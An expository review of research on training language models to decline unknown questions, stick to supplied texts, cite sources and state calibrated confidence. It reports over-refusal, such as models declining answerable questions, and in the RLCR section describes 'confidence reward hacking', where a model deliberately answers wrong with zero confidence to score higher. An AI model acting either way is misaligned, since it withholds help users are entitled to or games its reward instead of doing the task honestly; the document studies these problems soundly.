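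The HalluLens table also contains evidence against attributing Llama 3.1's refusals to the probe data alone. The Claude 3 models declined as often as the larger Llama 3.1 models, so another company's training can also produce a high refusal rate. Llama 3.3 70B declined far less than Llama 3.1 70B, and Meta may have changed the probe data, the preference data or something else between the two. Safety training could also have made Llama 3.1 more inclined to decline in general. Separating these causes would require an ablation that left out the probe data, which Meta has not reported.

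*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a better measure of false refusals by running each test twice. The model may decline questions in the first pass, and a new prompt then tells it to answer the ones it declined. If two models each decline 50 questions and then get 5 and 25 of them right, their refusal rates are identical, but the second model declined far more questions that it could answer correctly.

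Pan and colleagues used the two passes to estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means there is no such relationship. They used different prompts to make five models more or less cautious on SimpleQA. Accuracy and the F-score changed a great deal. The index changed little on average, though it rose noticeably for Gemma 3 12B.

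Across 16 models, a model's family predicted its index better than any other factor examined, including size. This suggests that training matters a lot, but it doesn't show which part of training is responsible.

### How people respond to refusals

Scoring rules usually give an abstention zero, but people may value it less than that. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the responses in advance, including false answers they were told to produce.

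The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups saw eight of each and two refusals, and the other two saw seven of each and four refusals. Within each pair, one group saw only a statement that the system could not answer, while the other also saw a reason, either too little information or conflicting information.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. In every group that saw refusals, they were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals. Answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, while true answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. On average, participants preferred false answers to refusals even though they had some doubts about the false answers, which they rated about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones.

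Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. It raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw two refusals, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 in the groups that saw four could have been due to chance. These groups saw refusals 11% or 22% of the time, far less often than a user would see them when asking Llama 3.1 405B the HalluLens questions.

The effect on trust was smaller. At the end, participants rated the system on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and intention to use it again, and the average rating did not differ significantly between the groups. But among people with a strong need for definite answers, the system that never refused scored 0.41 points higher than the others. These people were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so removing refusals to please them would expose them to more errors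 they would miss.

The study did not measure later behaviour, such as whether people checked the next answer or came back to the system. Because the responses were in random order, the researchers also could not test whether a refusal changed how people judged the answers that followed.

Nahar and colleagues found that people did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused. They take this as a sign that users do not see caution as evidence of good judgement. But refusing did not make the systems in the experiment more reliable when they did answer. Half of the answers were false in every group, so participants had no reason to rate any group's answers as more accurate. A system that mainly refused questions it would have got wrong might earn more trust over time.

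The satisfaction ratings matter more for training because they support Nahar and colleagues' warning that human feedback can reward guessing. Meta used human preferences in every round of Llama 3's training, so feedback that favoured answers may have worked against the refusals from the probe.

### Setting the refusal rate after training

A developer who sets the refusal rate during training must choose one level of caution for everyone, though a doctor and a quiz player would want different levels. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) leave the choice until the model is in use. They begin every target response in the fine-tuning data with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an ordinary response.

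The fine-tuned model begins each response with one of these markers, and it assigns a probability to the refusal marker. If that probability is above a threshold the operator sets, the system inserts the refusal marker, and the model usually then refuses. The operator can lower the threshold to get more refusals without retraining the model. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model points out that H. G. Wells wrote the book, but with a high one it answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

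Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. The requests include unsafe ones, incomplete questions and questions with no definite answer. Some runs also included about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble the refused requests but should be answered. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's refusals that were appropriate and the share of requests warranting refusal that it refused.

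| Added to the general conversations | Markers | F1 | Answerable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.644 | 1.3% |
| Refusals | None | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| Refusals | One for refusals | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | None | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | One for refusals | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | One per type of refusal | 0.935 | 11.6% |

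These results come from normal sampling, before any threshold adjustment. The contrast examples reduced false refusals more than the markers did, although the data contained ten times as many refusals. Average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. With Mistral 7B, the marker raised F1 by only 0.003, and false refusals increased from 12.1% to 14.5%.

Adjusting the threshold worked best with a separate marker for each type of refusal. Setting it to 0.1 for two types that the model had often failed to refuse raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and kept false refusals at about 12%. The same threshold on a single shared marker raised false refusals to 22.8%.

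Using one marker for both abstentions and safety refusals also means that switching it off reduces both. On XSTest, a separate set of safe and unsafe prompts, switching the marker off cut refusals of safe prompts from 16.4% to 5.6% and refusals of unsafe prompts from 90.5% to 63.5%. An operator who only wanted fewer false abstentions would have made the model much more likely to fulfil harmful requests.

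The control is not exact, since the response did not match its marker in about 5% of cases, often because the model gave a disclaimer and then answered anyway. The marker's probability also doesn't reliably predict how often the model will refuse, so an operator has to try several thresholds on test questions. In an experiment with questions about events in the news, false refusals never fell below about 35%, however high the threshold. Jain and colleagues attribute this to refusals the model had learned from the general conversations.

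The larger limitation for factual questions is that nobody built these refusals by testing what the model knew. Most are responses to requests that any similar model should decline, so the results do not show that the marker's probability would track gaps in one model's knowledge. A developer could test this by adding markers to data from a procedure like Meta's probe.

The news experiment also shows how easily refusals spread to other questions. After training on 2,000 refusals of questions about recent events, the model declined about 15% of ordinary TriviaQA questions, up from about 0%. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated past events prevented the increase. But to avoid copying from news articles, Jain and colleagues had another model write the answers to those questions and allowed it to make up information. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that training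 on such answers could teach a model to guess. The evaluation would not have detected this because the grader recorded only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was true.

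## Training models to answer from a supplied text

When a prompt includes a text to answer from, a model doesn't need to have already learned the answer. It has to find the right passage, stick to it, and detect when the text doesn't contain the answer. But the model may also have learned an answer earlier, so training has to teach it when to use the text instead.

### Quotations and a threshold for declining

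*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that cites its sources and can decline to answer. The researchers trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to respond with a claim, the title of a web page, and an exact quotation from that page. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog" and the quotation describes the cast of the cartoon Scooby-Doo. The software can restrict quotations to wording that appears in the source, so the model can't invent them.

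The training went through these steps several times:

1. Collect answers with quotations, at first by showing the pretrained model a few examples. Human raters judge whether each answer is plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation is enough to convince them that the whole answer is true).
2. Fine-tune Gopher on answers that pass both tests. The first set had about 5,000 examples.
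3. Train a smaller reward model, with 7 billion parameters, on about 33,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Like the raters, it sees the quotation but not the rest of the page.
4. Apply reinforcement learning with this reward model.

To answer a new question, the system searches Google, samples up to 64 answers based on the pages it finds, and picks the one the reward model scores highest. If that score is below a threshold, the user sees "I don't know". The language model itself learned to always answer, so an operator can make the system more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

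The table shows the results when the system declined 30% of the questions. A good answer is one that raters found both plausible and supported. The third column is calculated from the reported rates of good answers among the questions attempted, which were just over 90% and 80%.

| Test | Answering everything: good / bad | Answering 70%: good / bad | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (short factual answers) | 80 / 20 | 63 / 7 | 1.3 |
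| ELI5 (explanations) | 67 / 33 | 56 / 14 | 0.6 |

On the factual questions, declining removed about 13 bad answers and 17 good ones per 100 questions. Declining at random would have removed 6 bad answers and 24 good ones, so the reward model did much better than chance, but more than half of the questions it declined would have received a good answer. It did better on explanations, where it removed 19 bad answers and 11 good ones. Both tests were small (115 and 121 questions), and the rates for answering every question have margins of error of six or seven points.

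The reward model helped more by choosing between answers than by declining to answer. On the factual questions, the supervised model's first answer was good 50% of the time, while the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 was good 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the rate for first answers to 61% but lowered the rate for the best of 64 to 75%, possibly because it made the samples less varied.

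A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings, so the model would have had little to quote in support of a true answer.

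### Training on passages that contradict known facts

Many fine-tuning datasets include open-book questions, which come with a passage containing the answer. These questions can fail to teach attribution because their answers are usually true and often well known. If the model learned the answer in pretraining, it can produce the target response without using the passage, and training reinforces this as strongly as it would reinforce answering from the passage. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, avoid this problem by using passages that contradict the facts, so that answers from memory are wrong and the model has to use the passage to produce the target.

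Earlier researchers had made such passages by swapping names or dates in real ones, which can leave contradictions, such as a new date of birth beside the old age. Köksal and colleagues instead had a language model hallucinate the whole passage:

1. Give Google's PaLM 2-L a trivia question and have it write a passage and an answer, 24 times.
2. Discard correct answers, including those that differ from the reference only in form, such as "Plutos" for "Plutus".
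3. Discard examples in which the passage does not support the answer, then keep the best-supported one for each question.

This left 19,327 examples. In one, the question is who wrote *Lace*, *Savages*, *Crimson* and several other novels. The correct answer is Shirley Conran, but the generated passage names Judy Blume, so the target response is "Judy Blume". PaLM 2-L probably confused the two authors because both wrote a book called *Tiger Eyes*.

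The researchers fine-tuned T5, an older family of Google models, on different datasets and tested it on open-book questions. The table shows F1 scores for the 3-billion-parameter version. F1 here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer.

| Training data | TriviaQA | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original TriviaQA | 85.2 | 62.4 |
| Generated passages with true answers | 83.3 | 63.6 |
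| Generated passages with false answers | 81.7 | 65.7 |
| Original TriviaQA and false answers | 85.3 | 65.3 |

Training on false answers raised the average on the other datasets by 3.3 points, or 5.3%. Across five model sizes, the relative gain ranged from 4.5% to 8.0%. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on false answers outscored an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the original dataset.

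The generated passages with true answers, which serve as a control, raised the average by 1.2 points, so roughly a third of the gain seems to come from the generated text and the rest from the contradictions. The comparison is imperfect because only about half of the questions were the same in both datasets. The gain varied by subject, from 6.1 points on biomedical questions to none on a set of ambiguous ones.

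The false answers lowered the score on TriviaQA by 3.5 points, but adding the original data removed that loss and kept most of the gain elsewhere. All these tests supplied a passage, so they don't show whether the training damaged the model's recall without one. Every passage in the dataset also contains an answer, so the dataset teaches a model to use the text but not to decline when the text doesn't contain the answer.

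### When retrieved documents cause false refusals

Search tools often return documents that don't contain the answer. If the model knows the answer, declining is a false refusal unless the prompt told it to use only the documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* measured false refusals on short factual questions, after testing which ones each model could answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B declined none of the questions it knew when it had no documents, but 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant ones. Replacing one of the ten with a document that contained the answer brought false refusals back to zero.

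Irrelevant text can also make a model replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study of six models. In over 60% of cases, adding a passage made the models disregard an answer they had learned, whether or not the passage was relevant.

Fine-tuning can make this better or worse. The researchers compared R-Tuning, which labels questions by testing the model without documents, with in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents into the training prompts. They tried several versions of the second method:

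- With only irrelevant documents, the target was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" otherwise.
- With only supporting documents, the target was always the correct answer.
- A combined version used the irrelevant-only examples together with examples that mixed supporting and irrelevant documents. The target for the mixed examples was always the correct answer.

The third column of the table gives the share of known questions that the model declined. The other columns give percentages of all questions, calculated from the published precision and refusal rates.

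| Training | Ten irrelevant documents: correct / wrong / declined | Known questions declined | One supporting document among ten: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 / 53.0 / 36.3 | 35.5 | 86.3 / 13.7 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 8.3 / 20.0 / 71.7 | 67.8 | 79.3 / 13.7 / 7.0 |
| Irrelevant documents | 33.3 / 24.3 / 42.3 | 27.0 | 64.3 / 12.7 / 23.0 |
| Supporting documents | 40.0 / 60.0 / 0 | 0 | 82.7 / 17.3 / 0 |
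| Combined | 41.0 / 53.0 / 6.0 | 2.0 | 82.7 / 17.3 / 0 |

R-Tuning cut wrong answers but nearly doubled false refusals, and the model declined almost three quarters of the questions. Training with irrelevant documents worked much better when the search had failed, producing three times as many correct answers as the untrained model and fewer than half as many wrong ones.

That advantage disappeared when one document contained the answer. The model trained on irrelevant documents declined 23% of the questions and got only 64% right, compared with 86% for the untrained model. Its fine-tuning data included no helpful documents, so it had probably learned to ignore all documents. Every trained version gave fewer correct answers than the untrained model in this setting. The combined version avoided most false refusals, but it rarely declined any question, and more than half of its responses were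 wrong when all the documents were irrelevant.

The researchers added a check outside the model that measured its uncertainty with and without the documents, and let it answer from memory if its uncertainty without them was low. On prompts where all the documents were irrelevant, the check raised the share of responses that were either correct answers or appropriate refusals from 62.0% to 72.9% for the model trained on irrelevant documents, and reduced false refusals from 27.0% to 17.6%.

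### Recognising a flawed text

A document can be relevant and still not justify an answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 questions that the leading models it tested had all answered correctly, then used language models to introduce six kinds of flaw into the questions or their source texts.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. |
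| Contradiction | The text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. |
| Missing information | The question asks for a chief executive whom the text doesn't name. |
| False premise | The question is about a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist. |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives only two people's salaries. |
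| No factual answer | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes. |

Each flaw comes in three strengths. A competent model should still be able to answer when the flaw is mild, so the benchmark can detect false refusals as well as failures to refuse. The researchers had several models check every altered case and kept only the cases that all the models approved. A human expert accepted 93% of a sample.

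A refusal counts as correct only if the model also identifies the kind of flaw, so the scores understate how often models refused when they should have. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on questions with single documents, at 73.0%. On a second set of questions with several documents each, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. With single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it named the right flaw only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

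Models that missed fewer refusals generally made more false refusals, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens before answering improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that training can improve this ability, based partly on a comparison of OLMo 2 models after SFT and after DPO. The DPO versions identified flaws more accurately at every size. At 7 billion parameters they did so 3.4 times as often, but this was also the only size where DPO lowered answer accuracy. The largest DPO model still reached only 19.3% accuracy at identifying flaws. Because DPO changes both the data and the training method, the comparison doesn't show how much examples of refusal would help by themselves.

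### When memory and the text disagree

Some methods for improving recall make models less faithful to a supplied text. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on Llama 2 chat models. DoLa, CD and ICD change the probabilities of the next token by comparing two sets of predictions, such as those of a stronger and a weaker model. ITI and TruthX edit the model's internal activity to favour true statements. All five act while the model generates text and leave its parameters unchanged.

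To measure faithfulness, the researchers put false statements in the prompt and asked questions that depended on them. In one example, they wrote that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. They then asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the programme's creator is a citizen. Stan Lee's wife was a US citizen, so the faithful answer was German.

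| Llama 2 7B chat | TruthfulQA (MC2) | Answers faithful to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No added method | 54.6 | 68.5% |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 52.3% |
| ICD | 69.1 | 50.1% |
| ITI | 54.7 | 51.9% |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 26.7% |

Every method made the model less faithful to the supplied text. TruthX caused the largest drop, from 82.5% to 26.5% faithful answers, when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The methods made the answer from memory more probable and the answer from the prompt less probable, which supports the explanation that they make the model rely too much on what it has learned.

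But faithfulness can fall even when recall doesn't improve. ITI reduced faithful answers by nearly 17 points while leaving the TruthfulQA score almost unchanged. Some of this loss may come from general disruption to the model, since Bi and colleagues found that some of the unfaithful responses also failed to follow the required format.

This result may not extend to fine-tuning data, since Bi and colleagues did not test SFT or RLHF. In Google's Gemini comparison, attribution rose while inaccurate responses fell, which suggests that training can improve both skills. But the losses after R-Tuning with a supporting document show that fine-tuning data can also make a model use its sources less well. The outcome probably depends on whether the data includes enough examples where the supplied text should take priority.

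*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on fine-tuning by comparing pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. When a prompt contained a brief false statement, the tuned models followed it less often and more often gave neither the false answer nor the one from memory. For Gemma, such responses rose from 0 to 48. When a coherent passage supported the false statement, the difference almost disappeared, and both versions followed the passage 88% to 100% of the time. Bi and colleagues used brief statements, so their results may overstate how much faithfulness a model would lose with ordinary documents.

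Whether a model should follow a false text depends on the task. A lawyer who asks what a contract requires needs its terms, even if they contain a mistake. Someone who asks a general question would want the model to resist an unreliable web page in the search results. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between a model's memory and the prompt did little harm on tasks that required little knowledge but substantially reduced performance on tasks that required more. Pushing models to rely on the prompt could also backfire when their memory was the better source. Training examples should therefore make clear which source takes priority, with an instruction such as "using only this report".

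### What citation training does to the answers

Citations let readers check an answer, but training a model to add them can make its answers worse. Researchers therefore score the citations and the answer separately. Citation F1 combines how well the cited passages support each statement with how many of the citations are relevant. The correctness score covers the answer with its citations removed.

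Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained models to cite particular sentences in long documents. Their method needs no human labels, because it tests how the cited sentences affect the model's own probabilities. If *r* is a statement, *C* the whole document and *E* the cited sentences, the reward is

log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*).

If a citation is good, the statement should be probable given only the cited sentences and improbable without them. Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.20 given only the cited sentences and 0.02 given the rest of the text. The reward is the natural log of the ratio, ln 10, or about 2.3. If the citation points to an irrelevant sentence, the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.20, for a reward of about −3.0. This reward favours sentences that influenced the model, whereas GopherCite's raters checked only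 whether a quotation supported the claim.

The researchers sampled ten citations for each statement, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it to the original citation. They started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 45,000 examples with citations. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 11,000 automatically generated citation examples before the preference training.

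| Model | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 69.6 |
| LongCite-8B with preference training | 77.9 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompted to cite | 19.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT | 65.7 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT and preference training | 69.9 | 64.7 |

Preference training improved the citations with almost no effect on correctness. This makes sense because the two responses in each pair differed only in their citations. SFT greatly improved Llama's citations but lowered correctness by seven points. Chuang and colleagues think this happened because they did not mix in general instruction data. LongCite's training data did include it, and the model scored slightly higher on correctness (69.6) than one trained on the same questions and answers without citations (67.6).

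In the preference training, the preferred responses tended to have slightly longer citations, so a model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. In one test, this cut citation precision from 77.9 to 62.9. Chuang and colleagues prevented it by adding random nearby sentences to rejected citations that were shorter than the preferred ones, and precision then rose to 82.3.

In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) also found that SFT can harm the answers. Llama 3 8B answered less correctly after training on synthetic data with citation markers than after training on the same data without them. They suggest that a marker such as "[2]" carries little meaning for the model and interrupts the text. To address this, they replace the marker's internal representation with an average of the representations of the words in the cited document, so that the marker carries some of the document's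 meaning.

With the same training data, this raised average citation F1 from 32.8 to 53.2 and average correctness from 22.1 to 24.3. Correctness rose on two of the three test sets but fell from 16.0 to 13.8 on the third, where each question has many answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data was no better than a prompt, which scored 35.3 for citations and 22.1 for correctness.

Reinforcement learning can reward citations directly. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, has a judge model check each claim against its cited sources. Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, with a separate score for relevance. An uncited claim earns the support point only if it doesn't need a citation, so the model can't improve its score by leaving out difficult citations. *MCite-RL* (2026) tested whether such a reward is necessary for questions about documents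 with images. Citation precision rose slightly and soon levelled off without the reward, but kept improving when it was included, even on datasets not used in training.

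## Training models to state how sure they are

A model that hedges gives an answer it would withhold if it abstained, and marks that answer as doubtful. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a set of questions. If it declines them all, it avoids 40 mistakes per 100 questions but withholds 60 correct answers. If it says "probably" each time, the reader gets all 60 correct answers, with a warning that some of the 100 will be wrong.

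Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use this case to argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. How many correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, a common measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranges from 0.5 for a useless signal to 1 for a perfect one. Most scores fell between 0.70 and 0.85 in the published tests on factual questions that they reviewed. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of them.

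### Calibration and hedging by habit

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better. Each of the three hypothetical models in the table answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

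| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. The third is just as well calibrated and far more useful. A low calibration error alone therefore doesn't show that a model's hedges are informative.

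A model's hedging can reflect the habits of its training text rather than what the model knows. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that small pretrained models in English, Japanese and Classical Chinese hedged roughly as often as their training texts did, whatever the question. GPT-2 XL assigned much lower probabilities to invented historical events than to real ones, so it had some information about the difference, but it didn't hedge more on the invented events. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, which rarely hedges, almost never expressed doubt.

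A hedge can also match the model's own uncertainty without matching the facts. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty by asking a question many times and checking whether the answers agree. If a model answers every time that a lighthouse was first lit in 1868, its own uncertainty is close to zero, and an unhedged "1868" reflects that accurately, even if the correct year is 1871. Many researchers call hedging that matches the model's own uncertainty "faithful", a different sense of the word from keeping to a supplied document.

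### Learning confidence from graded answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to arithmetic questions. They sampled 100 questions of each type and measured GPT-3's accuracy. This gave about 10,000 training examples, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a target confidence equal to its accuracy on questions of that type. The method is simple but gives some poor targets. For instance, GPT-3 would learn low confidence in 10 × 10 = 100 because it usually got two-digit multiplication wrong.

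The training questions covered addition and subtraction. The researchers then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. They compared its stated confidence with three alternatives: the probability it assigned to its answer, the probability it assigned, after separate fine-tuning, to the word "True" following the answer, and one fixed confidence for every question. The table shows Brier scores and calibration errors, both multiplied by 100.

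| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier / calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 22.0 / 16.4 | 15.5 / 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer | 37.4 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 33.7 / 38.4 | 11.7 / 7.1 |
| One fixed value | 34.1 / 31.1 | 15.3 / 8.5 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best of the four on the first test but the worst on the second, where even a fixed value did slightly better. What GPT-3 had learned carried over to new questions, but not reliably.

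Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, collected about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, had Llama 2 and Mistral models answer them, and graded each answer right or wrong. They then trained a small set of added parameters to predict each answer's grade. An extra term in the training objective kept the model's predictions close to the original ones, and this term alone cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%.

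Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat prompting and sampling methods, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. The confidence estimates also stayed reliable on subjects that were rare in the training data, and they were lower for questions with no answer. The method uses a second set of parameters to produce a probability alongside the answer, but it doesn't teach the model to hedge.

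A model's stated confidence may not measure self-knowledge. After training, Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's mistakes better than Llama 2 7B did. Kapoor and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training data with unrelated wrong ones but kept the original grades, so a model could learn only which questions models tend to get wrong. It still did surprisingly well, though much worse than with the real answers. These models therefore learn partly which topics are hard and partly how to judge whether an answer fits its question.

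### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

A single confidence score is of little use for a paragraph that contains ten claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead judge a paragraph by its effect on a reader. They call the text linguistically calibrated if someone who relies on it can answer related questions with calibrated probabilities.

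They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using questions from TriviaQA:

1. Turn each question into a request for a paragraph on its topic and sample many paragraphs from the model. Have a stronger model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. Fine-tune Llama on the merged paragraphs.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write new paragraphs. A second model, standing in for a human reader, uses each paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true answer.

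If the paragraph leads the reader to give the true answer a 60% chance, the reward is ln 0.6, or about −0.5. The reward rises to about −0.05 if a confident, correct paragraph leads the reader to give the true answer 95%, and falls to −4.6 if a confident, wrong one leaves it with only 1%. Confidence therefore raises the model's reward when it is right but lowers it much more when it is wrong.

Band and colleagues found that their model was much better calibrated than a version of Llama rewarded only for correct answers, and at least as accurate, with both human and simulated readers. The advantage held on science questions, biomedical questions and biographies, which it was not trained on. Its calibration was also close to that of GPT-4 with various prompts, although GPT-4 was far more accurate. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to people who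 depend heavily on the model.

One biography shows the limits of this approach. The model wrote that it was uncertain whether the racing-car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. The doubt was appropriate, but Byrne was born in South Africa, so both options were wrong.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. Its reward is

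*a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence is accurate. The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward does not favor a worse one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.20.

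Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, the honest 60% answer would score −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The form of the penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31, so the deliberate mistake would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows experimentally that it can happen on practical datasets. Band and colleagues' logarithmic reward avoids the problem because it depends on the probability given to the true answer, which a deliberate mistake would lower.

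Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, and they removed the information needed to answer the question from some of these sets. They also tested the model on six other datasets.

| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy / calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 |
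| Correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, the correctness reward made calibration worse than it was before training, while RLCR halved the error. Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from RLCR's reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the correctness reward to write one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

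An error of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar datasets the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. In a version trained on mathematics, a brief round of SFT before reinforcement learning improved calibration on other subjects but reduced accuracy on them to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. All these models answer every question, unlike models trained with rewards for abstaining.

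### Whether hedges match the model's uncertainty

The standard test of faithful hedging comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* A judge model reads an answer and estimates how decisive it sounds, from 0 to 1. The researchers then sample 20 more answers to the same question, and the model's confidence is the share that do not contradict the first. The score is

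1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

If half the samples contradict "1954", the confidence is 0.5. A plain "It was 1954" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.5, while "possibly 1954" might have a decisiveness of 0.5 and score 1. The final score weights all confidence levels equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 overall.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged, although Google had trained Gemini to hedge on unanswerable prompts. Asking the models to hedge raised their scores only slightly in most cases. Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70 on one dataset, but scored 0.59 on the other. The models hedged more when asked, but often on answers they gave consistently, and they still sounded certain about answers that varied.

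Fine-tuning can do better. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and added a hedge to each answer according to how well it agreed with the others. For example, "possible" stood for 40% to 55% agreement, "likely" for 55% to 70% and "certain" for more than 90%. They then fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers. This method needs no reference answers and teaches the model no new facts.

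Scores for three models rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79, and the largest model's gains carried over to two other datasets. That model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Some of the hedges are odd. In one response, the model gives a person's name as its answer but calls it "unlikely" that the person directed the film, which a reader would probably take as a denial.

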